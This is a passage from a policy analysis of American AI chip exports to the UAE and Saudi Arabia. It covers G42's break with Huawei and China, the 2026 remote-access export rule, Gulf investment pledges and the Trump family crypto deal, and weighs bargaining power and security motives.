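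At a large site, remote rental is a more serious risk than smuggling. A full rack of Nvidia's newest processors weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so an inspector could easily notice that racks were missing, but counting racks wouldn't reveal whether a customer was using them remotely. BIS issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, which suggests it didn't think the earlier controls dealt with the problem.

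Another objection applies even if no Chinese user gains access. The United States wants computing power for itself, and the Abu Dhabi campus would equal a third of the roughly 15 gigawatts that the United States had at the start of 2026. Sullivan's argument for keeping frontier training at home or with close allies also depends on where data centres are, since a foreign government could seize one on its territory or lose it in a war. Those risks remain even though American companies will run most of the campus.

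Officials answer that the UAE must match its own building with investment in the United States. This helps if American companies are short of money, sites or power, because Gulf money and electricity let them build more in total. But if chips are the bottleneck, every processor in Abu Dhabi is one that an American site didn't get, and a UAE-funded data centre in the United States only increases competition for the same supply. Both shortages exist now, so the matching investment probably makes up for only part of the loss.

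The main argument for the chip sales is that they tie the Gulf to American technology. Soliman wants the region to stay "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows, and thinks American-run sites there could win customers in Asia and Africa before Chinese suppliers do. In May, Al Otaiba said of the Emirati commitment, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". The tie should strengthen with time, because engineers learn Nvidia's software and the chips need replacing every few years.

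This argument partly conflicts with the reasoning behind the 2023 controls. The Biden administration thought it could attach conditions because China had nothing as good to offer at scale. If that was right, the Gulf monarchies were unlikely to leave for Huawei, and Washington could sell slowly and ask for a lot. If China could have supplied them, selling quickly made more sense, but they could also have refused American conditions more easily. So far Abu Dhabi has accepted nearly every publicly known demand and waited a year for its first chips, which fits the view that it had no good alternative.

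## Ties with China: what was given up and what was kept

Abu Dhabi's main AI company had to break with its Chinese partners to get American chips, but other Chinese business continued in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### G42 breaks with Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, supplied much of G42's early equipment. Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) reported that White House officials told Tahnoon bin Zayed that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly warned senior Emiratis that it was "one strike and you're out".

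The New York Times made the dispute public in November 2023. Within two weeks, G42 announced it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", Space War reported. He wanted the department to consider trade restrictions, which could have cut G42 off from American technology altogether. G42 answered that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to believe, because in 2022 it launched a $10 billion technology fund called 42X with its headquarters in Shanghai and a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com running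 the office, EnterpriseAM reports.

The removal of Huawei's equipment is better documented. L'Orient Today, citing CSIS, reports that G42 dismantled and discarded the equipment in front of Microsoft officials. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra later called Microsoft's deal with G42 a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

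### Where the Chinese shares went

In February 2024 the 42X fund said it had withdrawn completely from China. Its holdings had included about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024). Peng Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in the country, Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence* reported.

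In July, however, Bloomberg reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over management of the 42X fund, which still held shares in ByteDance and JD.com. Both accounts could be accurate if G42 transferred its interest in the fund instead of selling the shares on the market. EnterpriseAM says that Lunate belongs to IHC, the listed conglomerate that Tahnoon also chairs. In that case, Tahnoon kept control of the Chinese shares that G42 gave up.

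*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, says G42 may have been trying to hide its ties to Beijing. The report is a partisan attack on the Trump family's business with the UAE, and its source for this claim is the same Bloomberg story. Pentagon officials had their own doubts about whether G42 would fully divest.

The transfer of a small shareholding in ByteDance matters less for chip diversion than the removal of Huawei's equipment, because the stake doesn't give a Chinese company access to chips in Abu Dhabi. It matters more as a guide to how Abu Dhabi interprets its promises, since the company left China as Washington had asked but its chairman apparently kept interests there.

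American officials accept some Emirati links with ByteDance. In January 2026 MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, acquired 15 per cent of TikTok's American business in a deal that Trump praised and that left ByteDance with a minority stake.

### Microsoft's assurances

According to Digitimes, Microsoft and G42 negotiated for a year, with officials from the US and UAE governments involved. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Huawei lost a large customer when G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud.

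The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which contains the binding standards that the UAE Embassy describes. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, and the two governments only gave advice. Microsoft later said that the standards also cover physical security and "know your customer" practices for identifying customers. Microsoft consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and changed the draft in response.

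A contract with G42 doesn't bind Lunate, the Emirati phone companies or the government's universities. It also makes Microsoft a kind of inspector for the US government. Microsoft can see much more of G42's operations than an official in Washington can, and it could lose its own export licences if it misses a breach. But the company plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, which gives it a reason to settle problems quietly.

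### The missile allegation

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had transferred technology to Huawei. The newspaper's sources said China then used the technology to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* cites two sources who said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

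G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", The Week reported.

No government has published evidence for the allegation. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, describes it as unconfirmed. Zalayat nevertheless states it as fact. The Senate Banking Democrats go further and say that G42 supplied American technology, a claim found in neither press account. Anonymous former officials can have their own motives, and relations between Abu Dhabi and the Biden administration were poor in 2022. But the allegation, if true, would help explain why officials pressed G42 so hard in 2023.

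FDD wanted the Trump administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Less than four weeks after the Financial Times story, the Commerce Department approved G42's first large purchase of Nvidia chips. Officials either doubted the allegation or thought G42's break with Huawei had dealt with the problem.

### What stayed

Chinese companies still do a lot of business in both countries. Zalayat writes that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent supply data and cloud infrastructure across the Gulf and help train local staff.

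| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei in the national AI company's data centres | G42 removed it | No public break like G42's |
| Huawei in mobile networks | Supplies 5G equipment | Supplies STC, the main telecoms company |
| Chinese cloud services | Alibaba opened a second Dubai data centre in 2025 | Huawei opened a Riyadh data centre in 2023; Alibaba has a joint venture with STC; Tencent announced a $150 million investment in 2025 |
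| Chinese AI models | The first K2 Think used Alibaba's Qwen | Aramco installed DeepSeek in its main data centre, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 |

Price is one reason Gulf governments keep ties with China. According to Zalayat, Chinese equipment and services cost tens of per cent less than American ones and usually come without conditions on human rights or military use. Gulf governments also have to allow for the possibility that a future American president will stop the chip sales.

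*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* contrasts Riyadh, which kept a Chinese channel, with Abu Dhabi, which closed its own. This overstates Abu Dhabi's break with China, since Huawei still works on Emirati phone networks. But the contrast does hold between G42 and the Saudi companies. Washington has pressed Riyadh about Huawei since 2019 without obtaining a break like G42's. The paper suggests that the size of Saudi Arabia's ties with China may make such a demand politically harder.

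According to Zalayat, Washington instead required both countries to keep systems containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips physically separate from anything that used Huawei technology before it approved the chips' sale in 2025. In its public statement on the licences, the Commerce Department mentioned security and reporting requirements but not Huawei, so the exact terms are unknown. If Zalayat is right, a Saudi company can run Blackwell chips in one building and Huawei servers in another.

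Aramco can run the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own machines without sending any data to China, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that such models become expensive to replace once a government has trained them on local data and built them into public services. American chip controls do little to prevent this, because Chinese models can run on Nvidia chips.

### Could China supply the chips?

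Huawei makes the most plausible Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly a third as many as one processor in Nvidia's GB300. The Ascend 950, which Huawei scheduled for 2026, was to reach about a fifth of the GB300's speed on 8-bit numbers.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips outperformed a 72-processor Nvidia rack but used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. By the earlier estimates, matching one gigawatt of Nvidia computing would require buildings for another 1.3 gigawatts, which would cost about $16 billion, and about $0.7 billion a year more for electricity. The Gulf monarchies could afford this, though it is expensive, and a ruler who feared an American cut-off might pay it.

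He would have much more trouble finding enough chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Adjusted for speed, that equals around 190,000 GB300 processors:

600,000 × 800 / 2,500 ≈ 190,000.

Estimates of how many Nvidia processors a gigawatt can power range from about 320,000, based on the power use of Humain's latest order, to Soliman's 500,000. Huawei's entire planned output of its chip would therefore fill 0.4 to 0.6 gigawatts, and most of it would go to Chinese customers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that all of Huawei's AI chips for 2026 would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

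Huawei may have exceeded these plans and forecasts, but even twice the planned number of 910Cs would fill only about a fifth of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus if China exported every one. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia only a few thousand older chips and had not closed a deal.

China's demand for American chips also suggests that it has few of its own to spare. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which increases domestic demand for Huawei's.

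A Gulf buyer would also face legal trouble. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. G42 could lose access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips by buying a few thousand from Huawei, which its American tenants wouldn't want anyway.

China is a good alternative supplier to the Gulf for phone networks, ordinary cloud services and models, but a poor one for the large data centres on which both countries are spending most of their AI money.

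### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre abroad and use it remotely. The Next Web reported that American officials had also worried that Chinese companies could buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in other countries.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rentals. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule applies worldwide and treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way as China.

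"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100, working on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

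The limit is about 200 of the newer GB300 processors, which fit into three racks. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold more than 300 times that number.

Even so, 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, but one the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. The rule therefore allows modest Chinese projects while blocking an attempt to train a frontier model in a rented data centre.

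Data-centre owners have duties of their own:

- If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- A data centre that already did so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Operators have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers.
- Use at linked data centres counts together.

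The last point would matter if Abu Dhabi replaced its single campus with a network of sites, as Reuters reported it might, because G42 couldn't treat sites that shared work as having separate allowances.

The rule probably changes less in the UAE than elsewhere, because BIS must already approve every end user before companies there can receive chips without a licence. Humain may have more to do, because it has users in many countries and now needs to know which of its large accounts belong to Chinese groups. Saudi Arabia's chip purchases still depend on individual licences, so failing to check these accounts could delay the next licence.

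The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a downgrade in their export-control status. Abu Dhabi, which gained its favourable status only in July, would have the most to fear from a downgrade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Abu Dhabi has put great effort into winning over the commerce secretary, but other officials set the terms of this rule.

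### Compliance, hedging and what outsiders can check

Abu Dhabi has given up some ties with China and kept others. G42 complied with US demands where Americans were watching and where a breach could lose it access to chips. Elsewhere, the emirate and its neighbours kept what Washington had not clearly forbidden, including Huawei's phone networks and Alibaba's cloud. Saudi Arabia has hedged more openly and has got chips more slowly as a result. Ambassador Al Otaiba's claim that the UAE is not hedging is fair for advanced chips but wrong for the country as a whole.

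G42 probably gave up little by breaking with China. The reported ByteDance stake was worth about 1 per cent of the fund's announced size, and Microsoft alone invested 15 times as much as the stake was worth. The break is therefore weak evidence that the ruling family would give up something it valued highly.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42's data centres use only Western-made hardware and keep the computers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems. Staff screen all customers and visitors, and Chinese nationals can't work there. G42 also monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a dangerously large model. Most of this comes from G42, which was lobbying for licences at the time.

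Researchers from CSIS toured one of G42's data centres. G42 and Microsoft told them that the controls matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. But they questioned whether those standards were good enough against state spies.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment from G42 | Accounts of the removal; one site visit | Sites that nobody independent has visited |
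| Leave Chinese investments | Some company registers and press reports | Who benefits from Lunate's funds |
| Keep Blackwell chips apart from Huawei systems | Almost nothing | Network plans and inspection results |
| Refuse large Chinese users | Almost nothing | Customer records and the work they run |

The new rule makes the last of these harder to check in one respect, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social network. The same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model within a day, so an operator has to monitor the customer's work or trust what the customer reports.

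Emirati assurances about China have come into question before. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose. According to Middle East Eye, leaked American intelligence suggested in 2023 that construction was continuing. Assurances about data centres are harder to check than those about ports, because satellite images can't show who a data centre's customers are.

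American officials can learn much more than the public, through Microsoft, licence reports and their own intelligence agencies, but they keep most of it secret. BIS doesn't normally publish licence applications, so when the 90 days end in February, outsiders may not learn whether any Gulf operator had Chinese customers large enough to require a licence.

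## Gulf money, chip replacement and who depends on whom

Abu Dhabi accepted American conditions on China because it needed American chips. American AI companies need more money than they earn, and Gulf rulers have a great deal to invest.

### The trillion-dollar pledges

In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Phenomenal World attributes the promise to MGX and G42, but the UAE Embassy presents it as the whole country's. The embassy's version is more plausible, since MGX aims to manage only a little over $100 billion. Saudi Arabia has pledged up to $1 trillion.

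These sums are very large relative to the two states' revenue. The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year, about 90 per cent of the UAE governments' combined revenue in 2024. The Saudi pledge equals more than three years of state revenue.

Neither government has published a running total of what it has spent. In July 2026 the Commerce Department put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026). Direct investment normally means owning at least a tenth of a business. Investors from all countries held about $5.7 trillion of it at the end of 2024, by the official American count, and those from Japan, the largest source, held about $0.8 trillion. The Emirati figure therefore probably includes smaller shareholdings and bonds. If the pledge uses the same loose definition, a fund could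 sell one American asset, buy another and count the purchase as new investment.

Saudi Arabia has a poor record of keeping such promises. When Trump visited Riyadh in 2017, the two governments announced $110 billion in arms sales. By late 2018 the kingdom had signed for about $14.5 billion.

The promise to match Emirati data centres with American ones is smaller than the overall pledge and easier to check, though no published rule sets the ratio. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, has spoken of Gulf investors who would "reinvest dollar for dollar". He now advises the technology company Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE that gains if the US government finds his argument persuasive. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, matching the entire Abu Dhabi campus would cost $190 billion, or 14 per cent of the pledge. Emirati investors would own a share of the American data centres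 and collect rent from them, so the matching investment isn't a fee either.

Gulf rulers' money gives them the most influence before they spend it. Once they have bought a data centre in the United States, they can't move it home, and the US government can freeze it, as it did with Iranian assets in 1979 and Russian assets in 2022.

### Shareholders and customers

Gulf funds own stakes in several leading American AI companies. Phenomenal World reports that MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Mubadala bought shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a later Anthropic round of $13 billion. MGX and the Qatari fund both invested in xAI's $20 billion round, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX. MGX also agreed with Nvidia, Microsoft and others to buy Aligned Data Centers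 for $40 billion. Most of these totals include other investors' money, so the Gulf funds contributed less than the figures suggest.

A minority shareholder can rarely tell a company what to do. Investors have more leverage when the company needs new funding, and early in 2026 Sam Altman was reportedly trying to raise $50 billion or more from the Gulf's sovereign funds. If the funds refused, they could make OpenAI's expansion slower and more expensive, but they couldn't easily stop it, because OpenAI has raised large sums elsewhere.

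G42 had much more influence over Cerebras, the Californian chip company that helped to develop Jais. Cerebras lost $177.7 million in 2022 on revenue of $24.6 million, according to Al Bayan. In 2023 G42 supplied 83 per cent of its revenue. In 2024 G42 advanced Cerebras $300 million for purchases so that it could pay its manufacturers, and agreed to buy or arrange purchases worth about $1.43 billion by the end of 2025. Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, told members of Congress that the Emiratis had brought the company almost back from the dead.

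Even then, the US government had the final say over G42's stake in Cerebras. A US security review of G42's planned share purchase helped delay Cerebras's listing, and G42 settled for non-voting shares. Nvidia has never depended on G42 as Cerebras did, because many large customers compete for its chips.

### The sale of World Liberty Financial

One Emirati investment went to the president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with the sons of Steve Witkoff, now his Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Eric Trump signed a contract to sell 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million to a company tied to Tahnoon bin Zayed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the newspaper's account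 that the first instalment of $250 million included $187 million for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to the Witkoffs.

| Date | Payment or decision |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Eric Trump signs the sale of 49% of World Liberty |
| March 2025 | MGX invests $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1, World Liberty's currency |
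| 15 May 2025 | Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveil the Abu Dhabi campus |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 and Humain |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the sale |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS gives the UAE favourable export status and lists G42 as an approved buyer |

*How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the two men who signed for Tahnoon's side hold top positions at G42, the company that wanted the chips. The purchase price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion when its only product was its own token.

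Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025) makes clear that MGX's $2 billion bought a minority stake in Binance. Phenomenal World wrongly describes it as money for World Liberty. World Liberty gained because MGX paid in its stablecoin, USD1, a token that the issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer holds the dollars in the meantime and can keep the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. Tahnoon's vehicle, which owns 49 per cent of World Liberty, might get part of that back.

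In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five senior Democrats asked for congressional hearings on whether the investment had influenced the arms sales and chip approvals that followed.

World Liberty's spokesman called the claim that the sale was linked to chips "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in it, according to Jaramillo's *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*. The White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that "there are no conflicts of interest". Its counsel said that Witkoff had divested from the company and stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. Trump has said he didn't know of the deal when his son signed it, The Defiant's *Senate Democrats Demand Hearings on $500M Trump-UAE-World Liberty Financial Deal* reported. In November 2026 he defended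 keeping his own stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

The order of events fits the critics' charge but doesn't prove it. Humain and G42 received licences for the same number of chips on the same day, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty has come to light. That suggests the administration would have approved Emirati chips without the payment. But only the UAE got the better export status in July, though its defence ties and wartime help could explain that. Sworn testimony or internal documents might settle the question, but neither is public so far.

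The conflict of interest is serious even if nobody traded chips for money, because the president was deciding what to sell to a man whose associates had just paid the president's family $187 million.

### How Saudi Arabia took over Aramco

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why foreign investors often lose power over time, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company drills for oil or digs a mine, the host government offers generous terms because it needs the company's money and skill, and the company can still go elsewhere. After the company has spent its money, it can't take the wells or the mine away. The main risk has passed, local people learn the business, and the government asks for more as the original terms start to look too generous.

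Saudi Arabia's oil followed this course. The kingdom was poor in 1933, when it gave Standard Oil of California a sixty-year concession, the exclusive right to look for and produce oil across a vast area. The company found oil in commercial quantities in 1938, and its local venture later became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco. In 1950 the king obtained half the profits. The government bought 25 per cent of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980.

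The Saudis paid for Aramco and kept its American staff, while the former owners went on buying the oil. Iran had tried to take control faster in 1951, by nationalising its British-run oil industry. Foreign companies boycotted the oil, and exports collapsed because Iran lacked tankers and buyers.

Legal ownership can also hide continued dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares oil concessions with "sovereign AI". It notes that oil states in the 1970s gained better contracts on paper but often couldn't see enough of the companies' operations to use their new authority. It also finds that Nvidia promotes national AI in language similar to that of Aramco, which once described its work as a partnership that would modernise the kingdom.

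### Data centres turn the bargain around

Yew and colleagues concede that the comparison is weak in one respect, because oil companies came to get a resource from the host country, while AI companies bring the resource with them. Vernon's argument depends on who has sunk money into something that can't move, and in Abu Dhabi that is mostly the host. G42 is paying for the buildings in Stargate UAE and probably owns the chips. If the American partners left, they would lose a site and some customers, while G42 would be left with a very expensive building that needs new American equipment every few years.

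So the Gulf states now hold the bargaining power that the oil companies lost after 1933, and they too may lose it as they build. Abu Dhabi could bargain hardest before it started construction. Saudi Arabia has built less, so it is freer to walk away.

Microsoft is the main exception, because it is putting its own money into data centres in the UAE. Abu Dhabi could in principle tax, regulate or seize them, but seized chips would lose most of their value within about five years, and no American company would send replacements.

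Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) similarly found that host countries did not generally gain bargaining power over foreign manufacturers as time passed. Where technology changes quickly, the host still needs the foreign firm for each new version.

Gulf engineers can learn to run data centres, much as Saudis learned to run Aramco. That would reduce the Gulf states' need for American operators, but it wouldn't help them make advanced chips, which requires designers, factories and machinery spread across several countries, most of them with close ties to the United States.

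### A gigawatt site after the last delivery

Suppose that Washington stops all sales to a full one-gigawatt site on the day it opens. At the power use of Humain's latest order, the site holds about 320,000 Nvidia processors, and by the earlier estimate they would rent for $13.3 billion a year. Three assumptions then determine what happens:

- One processor in twenty fails each year, and nobody can replace it.
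- New chips deliver 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, which lowers the market rent for old ones.
- New chips deliver 40 per cent more computing per unit of electricity each year.

The last two match long-run trends that Epoch AI has measured. The failure rate is a guess. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate of 9 per cent a year. However, a repair or restart can clear many such faults.

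| Years after the last delivery | Processors working | Yearly rent at market prices | Computing at a new site with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | $13.3bn | the same |
| 1 | 304,000 | $9.7bn | 1.5 times as much |
| 2 | 289,000 | $7.1bn | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 274,000 | $5.2bn | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 261,000 | $3.8bn | 4.7 times |
| 5 | 248,000 | $2.8bn | 7 times |

In the first year the technicians would hardly notice the shortage, since they could take parts from broken racks. Repairs are possible without Nvidia's help. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were fixing Nvidia chips that nobody could legally sell there.

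Software would be a nuisance by the second year. The chips would keep running their existing programs, but security holes would accumulate if the site couldn't get updates. Age alone wouldn't end software support that soon, because Nvidia didn't drop its 2017 data-centre chip from its main programming tools until 2025.

By the third year the site would earn less than half its original rent. Much of that decline would happen even without an embargo, because old chips lose value everywhere. The embargo would matter more in the fifth year, when the owner would normally spend about $32 billion on new chips. Soon after that, the old chips would earn less than the $2 billion a year that an American tenant might pay for the empty building. Such a tenant could move in with its own chips if Washington had barred only G42. If the ban covered the whole country, only buyers of Chinese chips could fill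 the building for its remaining 15 years of useful life.

This example assumes that customers stay. If Washington instead ordered OpenAI and Oracle out of Stargate UAE, most of the rent would stop at once. Microsoft did something similar on a smaller scale in July 2025, when it cut off service to an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft because of European sanctions, then restored it within days after the refiner went to court.

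A complete break would also leave Abu Dhabi with a huge computer and no American supervision. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 320,000 of these processors could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 18 days. The first 200 megawatts alone could do it in three months. MBZUAI's engineers have never completed a run near that size, but the chips would keep working for years, giving them time to learn. Washington therefore loses some leverage with each shipment, because the threat of a cut-off is stronger before delivery than after it.

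Washington regains bargaining power over Abu Dhabi as the chips age. If the whole 5-gigawatt campus opened, keeping it up to date would require about $32 billion of chips a year, and Abu Dhabi would have to stay on good terms with Washington to buy them. Sales of that size would also give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for them.

### Promises to and from the next government

Either side's successors may not keep its promises. Trump's officials dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule after four months, and BIS could withdraw G42's approval before it expires in April 2027.

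Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026), and from 3 January they can compel witnesses to testify. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House oversight committee, sent 12 notices on 18 November telling recipients to keep documents on several subjects, including alleged Trump family conflicts of interest. *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (Stevenson, 2026) stresses that such notices don't establish wrongdoing.

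Congress can't easily force Trump to cancel G42's approval, because he could veto a bill, but it can make renewing it embarrassing. The World Liberty purchase may have won Tahnoon goodwill in the White House, but it also gives the next administration a reason to reconsider everything he obtained.

The United States has made a firmer commitment to the UAE before. The George W. Bush administration signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the country in its last week in office, in January 2009. Barack Obama's administration negotiated a stricter version instead of dropping it, signed the new agreement that May and sent it to Congress for review. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the agreement runs for 30 years. The AI framework of May 2025 did not go through congressional review. A similar agreement for chips would be harder to write because chip technology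 changes much faster than reactor technology, but it would remain in force after a change of commerce secretary.

Gulf promises depend on even fewer people. In Abu Dhabi, Crown Prince Khaled may want his own men in charge of AI when he succeeds his father. Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman is 41 and could rule for decades, which makes his promises more durable than an American president's. But he has no publicly named heir, and nobody can say who would honour his pledges if he died. Both governments can also reverse policy suddenly because no legislature has to agree. They cut ties with Qatar in June 2017 and restored them in January 2021.

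Regular trade can partly make up for weak promises. If Washington delivers chips in yearly batches and Abu Dhabi invests in yearly batches, either can stop when the other cheats, and neither has much at risk at any one time. The chips' short life also gives both sides a reason to keep dealing. An oil company that had already drilled its wells had no such protection. The arrangement works best when both leaders expect to be in power for the next batch, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, about three years before chips delivered in 2027 would need replacing.

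## Security motives and the war with Iran

The case for easy bargaining with the Gulf monarchies assumes that domestic politics drives their AI projects. But both countries lie within range of Iranian missiles and rely on the United States to help defend them, so their rulers could also want American data centres on their soil for protection.

### Oil, protection and the attack of 2019

In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force to stop any outside power from taking control of the Persian Gulf. Eleven years later an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Zalayat describes an informal exchange behind such commitments, in which the Gulf states supplied energy in return for American security.

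Gulf rulers had reason to doubt that exchange after 14 September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles hit Aramco's plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and stopped about half of Saudi oil production. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed the attack, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. Donald Trump, then in his first term, said he hadn't promised to protect the Saudis. He imposed sanctions and sent about 3,000 troops and some air defences, but American forces didn't strike Iran. Zalayat therefore goes slightly too far in writing that there was no American response. In January 2022, a Houthi attack killed three people in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati officials thought American help came slowly.

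In Zalayat's account, the rulers concluded that oil wells would no longer bring American help and set out to build data centres that would. American companies would run so many of their services there that the world economy couldn't withstand an interruption, and Washington would have to defend the Gulf to prevent one.

Taiwan's chip factories are supposed to protect that island in much the same way. However, nobody could quickly replace those factories, while a company can move its software to any other data centre with room. The Gulf's share of the world's computing is also still small, whereas roughly a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. Stargate UAE had not yet opened when Zalayat wrote in January 2026. Alexander cites a forecast that the United States will have 50 gigawatts of AI computing by 2028, about 50 times the planned size of Stargate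 UAE.

The share could grow to about 14 per cent by 2034 if Abu Dhabi and Humain have all of their planned 5 and 6.6 gigawatts by then. This assumes a worldwide total of 82 gigawatts, a forecast by the investment company Brookfield that Alexander also cites. American companies would struggle to replace that much capacity at short notice, so the argument is more plausible for the 2030s than for today.

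The early history of the projects doesn't fit the security explanation well. The UAE appointed its AI minister in 2017, and the Saudi king founded the kingdom's AI authority two weeks before the Abqaiq attack. For four years after the attack, G42 kept buying equipment from Huawei, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make Americans depend on Emirati computers. Zalayat also quotes no Gulf official who gives protection as the reason, though few rulers would admit in public that they hoped to make Washington dependent on them.

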